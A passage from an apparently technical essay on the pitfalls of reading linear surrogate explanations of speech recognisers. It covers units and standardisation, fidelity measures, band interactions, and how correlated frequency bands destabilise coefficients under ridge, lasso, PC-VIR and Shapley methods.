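A shared unit can also be the wrong one for the question. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which each apple eaten per week reduces visits to the doctor by 1.5 and each orange by 0.25. Apples have the larger effect per piece of fruit. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar's worth of apples prevents 3 visits and a dollar's worth of oranges prevents 5. Someone adding noise to a recording can similarly compare bands per decibel or for the same noise power. The two comparisons can differ because decibels measure ratios, so the same noise power raises a quiet band by more decibels than a loud one. Suppose band 1 is 20 dB louder than band 2. Noise as powerful as band 1 would raise band 1 by 3 dB and the score by 1.5. The same noise power in band 2 would raise that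 band by 20 dB and the score by 2.

Standardising, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting, removes the dependence on units. Researchers sometimes standardise unintentionally, because many recognisers take band energies already normalised to unit variance. A surrogate fitted to those inputs would have coefficients of 0.5 and 1 for the two bands. One fitted to decibels would have coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1, so two research groups could publish opposite rankings of the bands for the same recogniser.

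However, standardised coefficients depend on the dataset. If the analyst refits the surrogate to recordings in which band 2 varies by only 3 dB, perhaps because one person read all the sentences at a constant distance from the microphone, the coefficients per standard deviation become 0.5 for band 1 and 0.3 for band 2. Band 1 now has the larger coefficient, although the recogniser is the same. King gives an example in which three data points have a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. Adding a fourth point that lies exactly on the line leaves the slope unchanged but nearly doubles the standardised coefficient. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* (2023) simulates a case in which, after standardisation, a feature with a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 9 appears to have a stronger effect than one with a slope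 of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

King concludes that standardising adds no information and can mislead. Gelman accepts that standardising doesn't settle which feature is more important, but recommends it as a routine first step because people will compare the numbers in a table whatever their units. He suggests dividing each continuous feature by two of its standard deviations, so that its coefficient is comparable with those of yes-or-no features. A feature that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so changing it from 0 to 1 is a change of two standard deviations. This scaling would suit a surrogate that combines band energies with a marker for whether the sound is voiced.

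Dependence on the dataset can be appropriate. An analyst who wants to know which band drives a recogniser's decisions on telephone calls should get a different answer from one who asks about studio recordings. Contributions depend on the dataset's averages, and losses depend on its variances. Neither depends on the unit, because a change of unit that multiplies a feature by a constant divides its coefficient by the same constant. If the recogniser is exactly linear, the raw coefficient is the only one of these measures that stays the same across datasets, but it is also the only one that changes with the unit.

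Scale can affect how coefficients are fitted as well as how they are read. With independent features, a ridge penalty of $\lambda$ and $n$ examples, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares coefficient by $n\sigma_j^2/(n\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$. With 100 examples and $\lambda = 100$, the coefficient of band 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while that of band 2 falls only from 0.1 to 0.099. The ratio of the per-decibel coefficients drops from 5 to about 2.5 because band 1's level varies less. If the analyst standardises first, the penalty halves both coefficients and their ratio stays the same. Besides the coefficients, readers therefore need the penalty, the stage at which any standardising took place, and each band's mean and standard deviation to work out the kind of importance they want.

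## How closely the surrogate matches the recogniser

The two-band recogniser in the last section had an exactly linear score, so a linear surrogate could reproduce it without error. A linear surrogate of a real recogniser always has some error, and the analyst has to find out how large it is and whether it affects how the coefficients should be read. The usual measure of how closely the two match is fidelity, the $R^2$ between the surrogate's outputs and the recogniser's.

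### Fidelity, label agreement and accuracy

People easily confuse fidelity with label agreement and accuracy. Label agreement is the share of sounds that the surrogate and the recogniser label the same way. Accuracy is the share that a model labels correctly.

Take the earlier recogniser that outputs 0.9 when bands A and B are both present and 0.1 otherwise. Its equally weighted surrogate is off by 0.2 on every mask. The mean squared error is 0.04 and the variance of the recogniser's output is 0.12, which gives

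$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.04}{0.12} = \frac{2}{3}$$

But if every output above 0.5 counts as /s/, the surrogate and the recogniser agree on every mask.

Agreement can also be high when the surrogate has learned nothing from the sound. Suppose a recogniser gives /s/ a probability of 0.9 in 5% of frames and 0.1 in the rest. A surrogate that always outputs the average, 0.14, agrees with it on 95% of frames and has an $R^2$ of 0.

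Unlike fidelity, accuracy depends on the true labels. The 38.2% for Pinto and colleagues' linear series, for example, is an accuracy, not a fidelity.

The surrogate's typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the recogniser's output, so even an $R^2$ of 0.92 means an error of 28% of a standard deviation. And because $R^2$ compares outputs, it is weak evidence about slopes. Suppose a recogniser's score is $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, where $x$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's coefficient is 1 and its $R^2$ is 0.995, but the recogniser's slope varies between −4 and 6. The coefficient predicts the effect of a one-unit change in $x$ to within 0.2, but it can get the sign wrong for a change of 0.01.

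A low $R^2$, on the other hand, doesn't always spoil the coefficients. Suppose the score $s$ is exactly linear in the band energies, with weights $w$, and the energies are normally distributed. Suppose also that the recogniser is so confident that nearly all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, with half of the sounds on each side. A linear fit to the probabilities then reaches an $R^2$ of only about $2/\pi$, or 0.64. But for normally distributed inputs, a result called Stein's lemma gives

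$$C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(x,\,p(s)\big) = w\;\mathbb{E}\big[p'(s)\big]$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the energies and $p'$ is the slope of the curve that turns scores into probabilities. The left side is the surrogate's coefficients, and the expectation on the right is a single number. The coefficients are therefore in exactly the same proportions as the recogniser's weights, although the surrogate misses more than a third of the variation. Fitting the surrogate to the scores instead would raise $R^2$ to 1, so an analyst who reports a fidelity also needs to state which output the surrogate imitates.

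### The sounds behind the number

A fidelity score holds only for the inputs on which the analyst measured it, and it can be misleadingly high on the sounds used for fitting. With 442 band energies and 443 sounds, least squares can normally reproduce any recogniser's outputs on those sounds perfectly. With 1,000 sounds, a surrogate fitted to random numbers unrelated to the energies still has an expected $R^2$ of about 442/999, or 0.44. Measuring fidelity on sounds not used for fitting avoids this problem.

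Fidelity, as measured by $R^2$, also depends on how much the recogniser's output varies across the test sounds. Suppose the surrogate's typical error is 0.1 on all recordings. On studio recordings, where the output has a standard deviation of 0.4, $R^2$ is $1 - 0.01/0.16 = 0.94$. On telephone calls, where the recogniser is less confident and the standard deviation is only 0.12, $R^2$ is $1 - 0.01/0.0144 = 0.31$. Measured in units of probability, the surrogate imitates the recogniser equally well in both cases. Reporting the typical error next to $R^2$ would show this.

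A local surrogate is usually tested on altered copies of one recording, many of them with about half of its components missing. A high $R^2$ on those copies is evidence that the surrogate matches the recogniser on damaged sounds, but a recogniser can behave differently on natural ones.

### The linearity score

Eshbaugh uses fidelity to describe the network itself, defining a network's linearity score as the fidelity of its best linear surrogate over a stated distribution of inputs. The best linear surrogate can't do worse than a constant, so scores below 0 come from fitting the surrogate on one sample and testing it on another.

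A network with two hidden layers first learned a made-up function, $y = x\sin x$ plus a little noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. It accounted for 98% of the variation in $y$. Its linearity score was −0.01, and a linear model trained directly on $y$ did no better. Because $x\sin x$ takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$, the trends on either side of zero cancel and the best line is flat. The coefficient alone would suggest that $x$ doesn't matter, although $x$ is the network's only input. In this case the linearity score clearly shows that the surrogate doesn't match the network.

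In the insurance experiment described earlier, the surrogate's fidelity was high, at 0.92, yet it predicted the true costs worse than a linear model trained directly on them. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over this linear baseline came from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. This is plausible, since the advantage was nine points of $R^2$ and the surrogate missed a similar amount, 8% of the variation in the network's output. A surrogate can therefore match a network well and still lose all the accuracy that the network's extra complexity added.

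If the part of the network's predictions that the surrogate missed had been unrelated to the network's own errors, the surrogate's $R^2$ on the true costs would have been at most about eight points below the network's. It was twenty points below, so the surrogate must have tended to err in the same direction as the network, but by more.

The last experiment tested fidelity on unfamiliar inputs, using California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network with one hidden layer on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested it on that group and on the bottom and top 10%. The table gives root-mean-square errors against the true prices. The surrogate's errors are the network's errors plus the reported differences.

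| Test homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same for the middle and highest income groups. But the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle group and better than the network in the highest, so fidelity could not be used to tell which model's price predictions to trust.

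Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity in the poorest tenth to highly nonlinear behaviour by the network there, but it could also have other causes. If the surrogate was fitted only to the middle group, it would score badly even on a network that was linear among the poorest homes, if the slope there differed from the middle group's. Or the network's outputs may have varied less in the poorest tenth, as in the telephone example. Fitting a new surrogate to the poorest tenth and reporting its typical error would distinguish these explanations.

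All of these are small networks, and the real datasets are tables with a handful of meaningful columns, so the figures don't carry over to speech. But the difference between imitating a network and capturing what made it accurate still applies. A linear surrogate's coefficients can't explain why a deep recogniser beats a linear classifier, however high the surrogate's fidelity.

### Needing both bands, or only one

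Coefficients and fidelity together can still leave open how a recogniser uses its bands. With equal weights on all masks, the recogniser that needs only one of A and B gets the same coefficients, 0.4 and 0.4, as the one that needs both. Their fidelities are identical too:

| Bands present | Both-bands recogniser | Its surrogate | Either-band recogniser | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
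| One of them | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every error is again 0.2 and the variance is again 0.12, so $R^2$ is two thirds for both recognisers. To see why, let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be 1 when a band is present and 0 when it is absent. The recognisers are exactly

$$f_{\text{both}} = 0.1 + 0.8\,z_A z_B$$

$$f_{\text{either}} = 0.1 + 0.8\,z_A + 0.8\,z_B - 0.8\,z_A z_B$$

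A linear surrogate has no product term, so it replaces $z_A z_B$ with the best linear approximation, $\tfrac12 z_A + \tfrac12 z_B - \tfrac14$. The remainder is $(z_A-\tfrac12)(z_B-\tfrac12)$, multiplied by 0.8 for the both-bands recogniser and by −0.8 for the either-band one. The two surrogates' errors are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, and the sign does not affect $R^2$ because $R^2$ squares the errors.

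The product term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one band depends on the other. Here, a positive interaction means that neither band is useful alone, and a negative one means that the bands are redundant, since each can stand in for the other. The bands could be redundant for /s/, for example, because its hiss covers several kilohertz and a recogniser might accept either the lower or the upper part. Filtering out one part would stop the both-bands recogniser from detecting the /s/ but would not affect the either-band one. A sound engineer could not predict which would happen from equal coefficients of 0.4.

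The surrogates differ in their intercepts, which are −0.1 for the both-bands surrogate and 0.3 for the either-band surrogate. With a threshold of 0.5, the both-bands surrogate outputs /s/ only when both bands contribute 0.4, and the either-band surrogate outputs it when at least one does. Both surrogates therefore reproduce every decision of their recognisers. A bar chart of the coefficients does not show this difference if it leaves out the intercept, as charts of feature importance commonly do.

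Narrow weighting gives the two recognisers different coefficients. Without a ridge penalty, their coefficients for a band always add up to 0.8, because least squares is linear in its targets and the two formulas above add up to $0.2 + 0.8z_A + 0.8z_B$. At LIME's default width the coefficients are 0.62 for the both-bands recogniser and 0.18 for the either-band one, and in the narrow limit they are 0.8 and 0.

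The zero coefficients don't show that the either-band recogniser's output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when both bands are removed, and fidelity doesn't help to interpret them. As the weighting narrows around the complete sound, the weighted mean squared error tends to 0 for both recognisers, but $R^2$ tends to 1 for the both-bands recogniser and to 0 for the either-band one. The either-band recogniser's output hardly varies close to the complete sound, so a surrogate has almost no variation to account for.

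With two bands, adding a product term would give the surrogate an $R^2$ of 1, and four runs of the recogniser (with both bands, with each alone and with neither) are enough to determine the interaction exactly. Ten bands have 45 pairs, which is still manageable. But a recogniser that needs any three of its ten bands also has interactions among larger groups, and an explanation that lists them all is no longer simple.

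### One set of weights for many sounds

Averaging over masks hides how frequency bands interact within a recording. A global surrogate also averages over recordings, which hides any differences in how the network weights the bands in each one.

In one kind of network it's possible to write these weights down. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero if it isn't. For any given sound, some units are on and the others are off. Deleting the units that are off leaves only weighted sums of weighted sums, which multiply out to a single set of weights on the input. Consider a score built from two such units, where $a$ and $b$ are the levels of two bands in decibels, both positive:

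$$s = \max(0,\,a-b) + \max(0,\,b)$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, both units are on and the score is $(a-b)+b = a$, with weights 1 and 0. If $b$ is larger, the first unit is off and the score is $b$, with weights 0 and 1. The score is therefore the level of the louder band. If the two levels are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and spread, a global surrogate has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an $R^2$ of about 0.73. This is a fairly good fit, but the network never applies those weights to any sound. *Context-Adaptive Inference* calls this a phantom population, an average case that matches none of the groups in the data.

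*Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* (Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to networks that model the brain's responses to speech, rather than to speech recognisers. Five epilepsy patients with electrodes in or on the brain listened to half an hour of stories. For each of 97 electrodes, the researchers trained a network to predict the activity from the preceding 400 milliseconds of the spectrogram. The networks predicted better than ordinary linear models at 87 of the 97 electrodes, raising $R^2$ by 0.10 on average after a correction for noise in the recordings. The improvement was 0.07 in the region that includes the primary auditory cortex and 0.13 in a mostly nonprimary region.

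Keshishian and colleagues could rewrite each network exactly as a different linear function for every moment of speech, because the networks had ReLU units and no constant terms in their hidden layers. Each function has 1,280 weights, one for each combination of 32 frequency channels and 40 time steps. They found that the pattern of weights sometimes grew or shrank while keeping its shape, sometimes slid along in time so that the network kept responding to a sound that had already passed, and sometimes changed shape.

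How much averaging distorts the pattern depends on how the pattern varies. If it only grows and shrinks, the average has the right shape, so the bands keep their ranking. Sliding blurs the average in time. If the pattern changes shape, the average mixes different patterns, and a band with a large positive weight at some moments and a large negative weight at others can end up near zero.

For these electrodes, the averages were often reasonable summaries. The average of an electrode's functions over all moments closely resembled the single linear model for that electrode, though less closely where the network was more complex. After correcting for the sliding, Keshishian and colleagues clustered each electrode's functions and found only one main cluster at 84.9% of the electrodes. At the rest, the networks switched between distinct patterns. But the clustering compared shapes and ignored size,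 and functions within one cluster can still vary a good deal.

Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017), in *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, also applied this method to networks trained to turn acoustic features into phoneme labels, constructing the exact linear function for each input. They report that the networks form prototypical functions to cover the variation within each class. So even a surrogate for a single phoneme may average over several ways of recognising it.

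Mixing groups of recordings can reverse the signs of the weights as well as blur them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists Simpson's paradox, a reversal of a trend when groups are pooled, among the dangers of fitting one model to mixed data. Suppose an extra decibel in one frequency band raises a recogniser's score by 0.1 in both studio recordings and telephone calls. The band averages 60 dB in the studio and 40 dB on the telephone, with a standard deviation of 2 dB in each. For unrelated reasons, the recogniser's average score is 2 in the studio and 5 on the telephone. If half of the recordings are of each kind, a surrogate with only this band as its feature has a coefficient of −0.14 and an $R^2$ of 0.90. The surrogate has excellent fidelity overall, but its coefficient has the wrong sign for every recording. Measuring fidelity within each group would reveal the problem.

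Rewriting the network for each sound avoids averaging, but Keshishian and colleagues note that it doesn't work for networks with recurrent connections, which feed earlier results back in. Constant terms in the hidden layers would also add an amount to the output that no input weight accounts for. The weights for one sound are exact only until a change in the sound switches some unit on or off. In the louder-band example, if $a$ is 61 dB and $b$ is 60 dB, the weight of $b$ is zero, but raising $b$ by 3 dB raises the score by 2.

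### Rudin's objection and the case for idealisation

Some researchers think any imperfect surrogate is inadequate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". A completely faithful surrogate would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate misrepresents the model somewhere. If a surrogate is wrong about the model 10% of the time, a user who can't tell whether a given explanation is right can't trust the explanation or the model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that people can understand directly.

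Rudin thinks another problem is more important, which is that a surrogate can perform almost identically to the original while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But Rudin writes that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all beyond its correlations with age and criminal history. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

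I think the argument from 90% agreement is weaker than it looks. An analyst who has both models can detect the 10% by running both on the sound in question. The larger problem is the other 90%, where the surrogate's output matches the recogniser's but its explanation may still be wrong. Rudin's alternative, using a simple model in place of the complex one, also loses a lot of accuracy in speech recognition. Rudin argues that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, but accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Speech seems closer to vision, judging by the gap between Pinto and colleagues' linear series and the full network.

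*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports that the objection has since gained formal support from proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to produce an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful to the model's predictions. These proofs rule out a general guarantee of finding such an explanation, but one can still fit a surrogate by least squares and measure its error on a few thousand sounds, which takes seconds once the recogniser has run.

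Knowing the size of a surrogate's error may be enough to answer a particular question. Suppose a surrogate's outputs are always within 0.05 of the recogniser's for any change of up to 6 dB in one band of a recording. If the surrogate predicts that a 6 dB cut will lower the probability of /s/ by 0.5, the true fall is between 0.4 and 0.6, because the surrogate can be off by 0.05 both before and after the cut. This is accurate enough to show that the cut lowers the probability, but if the predicted fall were only 0.04, the true probability could rise or fall. An average measure of error such as $R^2$ supports only a weaker conclusion, which holds for most sounds but not necessarily for this one.

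Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that a false assumption doesn't in itself make a model faulty. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that the particles in a gas don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference. She contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the Dutch health institute later dropped it. The comparison is relevant to surrogates because a ranking of frequency bands also divides responsibility among sources. An approximation that shifts responsibility from one band to another defeats the ranking's purpose, even if the total is right.

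Sullivan still criticises LIME and SHAP. One strict test requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original model for every input, but in a comparison she cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement. In another test, which she calls elimination, an analyst removes any feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the model's decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that had run this test, but she doubted that LIME and SHAP would reliably pass it, given evidence that people can manipulate them to hide the most important feature.

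Elimination reveals the mistake with the either-band recogniser under narrow weighting. The coefficients of A and B are both zero, so the analyst removes both bands, and the output falls to 0.1. But with equal weighting, only band C counts as irrelevant, and removing it doesn't change the output. The surrogate passes the test and matches all the recogniser's decisions, although its coefficients don't show that either A or B alone is enough.

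Neither test guarantees a unique answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Surrogates for a single recogniser can differ in the same way. If two frequency bands nearly always rise and fall together, a surrogate that puts all its weight on one band can have almost the same fidelity as one that puts it all on the other.

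## Correlated frequency bands and unstable coefficients

Neighbouring frequency bands in speech often carry much the same information, so the data may not determine the surrogate's coefficients well.

### Why bands rise and fall together

Some of the correlation comes from the way programs compute band energies. In the usual mel filter bank, each filter overlaps its neighbours, so neighbouring bands share some of the same sound energy. Frames of 25 milliseconds that start 10 milliseconds apart share 60% of their samples. The rest comes from speech itself. A formant can be wider than a single low-frequency band, the tongue and lips move slowly compared with a 10-millisecond step, and a louder voice raises nearly every band. Loudness alone can produce a high correlation. If it varies with a standard deviation of 10 dB, and two bands each also vary independently with a standard deviation of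 2.3 dB, the correlation between the bands is $100/(100+2.3^2)$, or 0.95.

Distant bands can be related too. Ueda and Nakajima (2017), in *An acoustic key to eight languages/dialects*, passed sentences from 90 speakers through 20 filters modelled on the ear and looked for a few factors that explained the changes in power. In every language, three factors divided the spectrum into four regions, with boundaries near 540, 1,700 and 3,300 Hz. One factor covered both the lowest region and the one from 1,700 to 3,300 Hz, and a different factor covered the region between them. But the three factors together explained only 33 to 41% of the variance, so bands within a region also vary considerably on their own. Correlations near 0.95 are more likely between neighbouring bands or successive frames than between any two bands in a region.

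### Many coefficients for the same predictions

Suppose two bands always have the same level, and a recogniser's score is 0.6 times the level of band 1. Any surrogate whose two coefficients add up to 0.6 reproduces the score perfectly, with a fidelity of 1. Infinitely many pairs of coefficients do this, including (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.3, 0.3) and (5, −4.4). But if band 1 alone rises by one decibel, these four surrogates predict score changes of 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 5, respectively.

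Real bands are not identical, so least squares does give a single answer, but the answer can be very imprecise. Take two bands with a correlation of $\rho$, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst fits the surrogate to $n$ independent sounds and its typical error is $\sigma$, the variance of each coefficient is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,(1-\rho^2)}$$

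With $\rho = 0.95$, the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is 10.3, so a coefficient's variance is about ten times what it would be for independent bands, and its standard error is 3.2 times as large. With more than two bands, $\rho^2$ is replaced by the share of a band's variance that all the other bands together can predict. This share can be very high in a surrogate with 442 band energies, because most bands have neighbours on both sides and in the frames before and after.

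Correlation between bands can make a surrogate rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the best-fitting weights are 0.35 for band 1 and 0.25 for band 2, the typical error is 0.32, and the analyst uses 100 sounds. Fidelity is about 0.77. Each coefficient has a standard error of 0.10, but the difference between them has a standard error of 0.20, twice the true difference of 0.10. If the errors are roughly normal, the surrogate ranks the bands in the wrong order about 31% of the time, compared with about 1% if the bands were independent.

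These errors come from the nonlinear part of the recogniser's score, since the recogniser normally gives the same output each time for the same sound. If the score were exactly linear, the surrogate would have no error, and least squares would recover both weights at any correlation short of 1. Correlated bands therefore increase the errors most when fidelity is low. An analyst can roughly restore the precision lost to a correlation of 0.95 by running the recogniser on ten times as many sounds, none of which need labels.

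But using more sounds only brings the coefficients closer to those of the best linear fit, which is itself sensitive to correlation between the bands. If the nonlinear part of the score covaries with the difference between the two bands, it affects the difference between their coefficients. For the same covariance, this effect is 20 times as large at a correlation of 0.95 as for independent bands.

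### What ridge and lasso do with a correlated pair

Penalties make the coefficients more stable, but they add a criterion unrelated to the recogniser. If two identical bands need a total weight of 0.6, ridge splits it evenly because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 0.18 for an even split and 0.36 if one band gets all the weight. The lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is 0.6 for every split without negative weights. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove more generally, in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, that ridge-type penalties give identical features identical coefficients, while the lasso has infinitely many solutions for such features.

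With a correlation of 0.95, ridge mostly shrinks the difference between the two coefficients. The lasso lowers both by the same amount until one reaches zero, so it preserves the difference, which the data determine poorly. The table shows two fits that the example above could produce from different samples of 100 sounds. The penalty $\lambda$ is $0.1n$ for ridge and $0.8n$ for the lasso.

| Sample | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
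|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.35 and 0.22 | 0.20 and 0 |
| B | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.25 and 0.32 | 0 and 0.19 |

An analyst using the lasso would conclude from sample A that band 2 doesn't matter, and from sample B that band 1 doesn't. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes the lasso's choice within a correlated group as fairly arbitrary and sensitive to small changes in the training data. Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties, so that strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together.

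Ridge regression can give weight to a band the recogniser ignores. Suppose the score is exactly $0.6x_1 + 0.45x_3$, where band 3 is independent of the others and the unused band 2 has a correlation of 0.95 with band 1. With $\lambda = 0.01n$, the three coefficients are 0.55, 0.05 and 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.1n$, they are 0.39, 0.19 and 0.41, so band 2 appears to matter and band 3 ranks above band 1. Fidelity is still 0.99, so high fidelity doesn't show that the penalty preserved the ranking.

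### The total effect of the group

The sum of the two coefficients is much better determined than either one. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1 + \hat w_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,(1+\rho)}$$

which falls as the correlation rises. In the example with 100 sounds, the sum is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.03, even though the order of the two bands is hardly better than a guess.

*Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable* (Tsao, 2018) proves this for larger groups and illustrates it with 13 measurements of the heat given off by cement. Two ingredients had a correlation of −0.97. After reversing the sign of one, Tsao estimated their standardised coefficients as 27.5 and 8.4, with standard errors of 37 and 39. The average of the two was 17.9, with a standard error of 1.6. If the features are not standardised, the average has to weight each coefficient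 by its feature's spread.

*Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (Tsao, 2018) interprets such a group effect as the expected change in the output when the features change together. This interpretation suits questions about differences between speakers' voices better than questions about an equaliser, which can change one band alone. Tsao's result requires the group to be at most weakly correlated with the features outside it. Speech may not meet this condition, because changes in loudness affect nearly all the bands together.

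Removing correlated bands one at a time understates their importance as a group. With weights of 0.35 for band 1 and 0.25 for band 2, leaving out both bands loses all the variance that the pair explains. Leaving out only band 1 and refitting the surrogate loses 3.4% of that variance, and leaving out only band 2 loses 1.7%, because the remaining band carries most of the same information.

### Grouping bands

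The simplest remedy is to merge neighbouring bands before fitting. Ueda and Nakajima's boundaries offer a grouping based on speech, and listeners need little more detail than this to understand a sentence. *Three Factors Are Critical in Order to Synthesize Intelligible Noise-Vocoded Japanese Speech* reports that Japanese sentences rebuilt from three such factors were intelligible, although the factors explained only 47.9% of the changes in power.

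A recogniser may use some of the detail that listeners don't need, and a surrogate with four wide bands can't show whether it does. If the recogniser relies on a narrow band near 5,000 Hz to identify "see", the surrogate can only give a single coefficient to everything above 3,300 Hz. Grouping frequencies into wide bands may also leave some correlation, because the lowest band and the one from 1,700 to 3,300 Hz share a factor.

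### Principal components and PC-VIR

Principal component analysis replaces correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them. For the pair of bands, the components are the sum, which contains 97.5% of the variance, and the difference, which contains the rest. Regression on the components avoids collinearity, but the analyst then has to translate the result back into the original features.

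Carignan and Egurtzegi (2021), in *Principal components variable importance reconstruction (PC-VIR)*, developed a method for this while studying a variety of Basque. They wanted to know whether speakers still pronounce a historically nasal /h/ with air passing through the nose. For each of six speakers, they reduced 20 acoustic features to an average of 5.8 components, keeping those that contained at least as much variance as one original feature. They then fitted a logistic regression to tell nasal from oral vowels, using about 258 nasal and 278 oral examples per speaker. The importance of feature $j$ is

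$$z'_j = \sum_i z_i\,\alpha_{ij}$$

where $z_i$ is component $i$'s coefficient divided by its standard error, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the correlation between the component and the feature. Scores above 0.98 count as moderately important and scores above 1.372 as strongly important, in either direction.

Six features came out as strongly important, four as moderately important and ten as unimportant. The strongly important ones included the difference in level between the first formant and a nasal resonance, which was smaller in nasal vowels. As a check, Carignan and Egurtzegi fitted a separate model for each feature. Without a correction for multiple tests, the two approaches agreed on the significance of 17 of the 20 features. Models using the features PC-VIR selected classified 66 to 67% of new examples correctly, about the same as partial least squares, an established alternative (67.3%).

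The agreement with the single-feature models is less reassuring than it looks, because it follows largely from the formula. In an ordinary linear regression that keeps all the components, scaled to unit variance, each $z_i$ is proportional to the component's covariance with the target $t$. Each standardised feature is the sum of the components multiplied by its $\alpha_{ij}$. Therefore

$$z'_j \;\propto\; \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_i, t) = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, t)$$

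where $p_i$ is component $i$. PC-VIR then ranks features by their plain association with the target. For logistic regression and a reduced set of components, this holds only approximately.

Measuring association is reasonable when the question is how nasal vowels differ from oral ones. Carignan and Egurtzegi fitted their models to phonetic labels, not to a recogniser's outputs, and recommend the method only for exploration. In a surrogate, the method would assign importance to bands the recogniser doesn't use. If a recogniser's score is $0.6x_1$ and band 2 has a correlation of 0.95 with band 1, the method's scores for the two bands are in the ratio 0.60 to 0.57 when both components are kept. Dropping the small component, as the selection rule would, makes them equal. Carignan and Egurtzegi also warn that contributions with opposite signs can cancel if the features don't vary together, as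 phonetic measurements usually do.

### Mapping cepstral weights back to bands

MFCCs are another set of less correlated features. Tracey, Volfson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards interpretable speech biomarkers* that each is a sum of log mel energies weighted by a cosine. The first adds up all the bands, and the second compares low bands with high ones. Higher-order MFCCs capture finer patterns across the spectrum, and their physical meaning is harder to state.

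As with the kernels that Pinto and colleagues derived, a linear surrogate fitted to MFCCs still has a weight for every band. If cepstral coefficient $k$ is $c_k = \sum_j D_{kj}x_j$ and the surrogate gives it a weight of $u_k$, the weight of band $j$ is

$$w_j = \sum_k u_k D_{kj}$$

With four bands, for example, the second MFCC has cosine weights of 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. If the surrogate's weights are 0.2 for the first MFCC and 0.5 for the second, the band weights are 0.66, 0.39, 0.01 and −0.26. An analyst who standardised the MFCCs before fitting the surrogate has to divide each surrogate weight $u_k$ by the standard deviation of its MFCC before calculating the band weights.

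*Voice disorders classification using machine learning* (2026), a review, found that 43 of 80 studies used MFCCs and that none of the 80 reported which features their models relied on. The review describes MFCCs as "lossy and non-invertible", but the mapping still works because it needs only the transform from bands to MFCCs, not its inverse. The mapping fails for summaries such as the maximum or standard deviation of an MFCC over a recording, because these aren't linear in the band energies.

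Using MFCCs makes the band weights more stable only if the analyst leaves out the higher coefficients. If the analyst keeps as many MFCCs as there are bands, least squares gives the same band weights as a direct fit, and they are equally unstable. Keeping only 13, a common choice, forces the weights to vary smoothly across frequency. A recogniser that depends on one narrow band would then appear to depend on neighbouring bands too.

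The weights also depend on the highest frequency included. When Tracey and colleagues raised this limit from 8 to 12 kHz, the second MFCC seemed better at separating women with frontotemporal dementia from healthy women. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.69 to 0.82, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Shapley values when bands are correlated

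Correlation leaves a linear model's interventional Shapley values unchanged, but its observational ones share credit among correlated bands. For two standardised bands that are both one standard deviation above average in a recording, the observational value of band 1 works out as

$$\phi_1 = \Big(1-\frac{\rho}{2}\Big)w_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,w_2$$

If the coefficients are 0.6 for band 1 and 0 for band 2, and the correlation between the bands is 0.95, the observational values are 0.315 for band 1 and 0.285 for band 2, even though the model does not use band 2.

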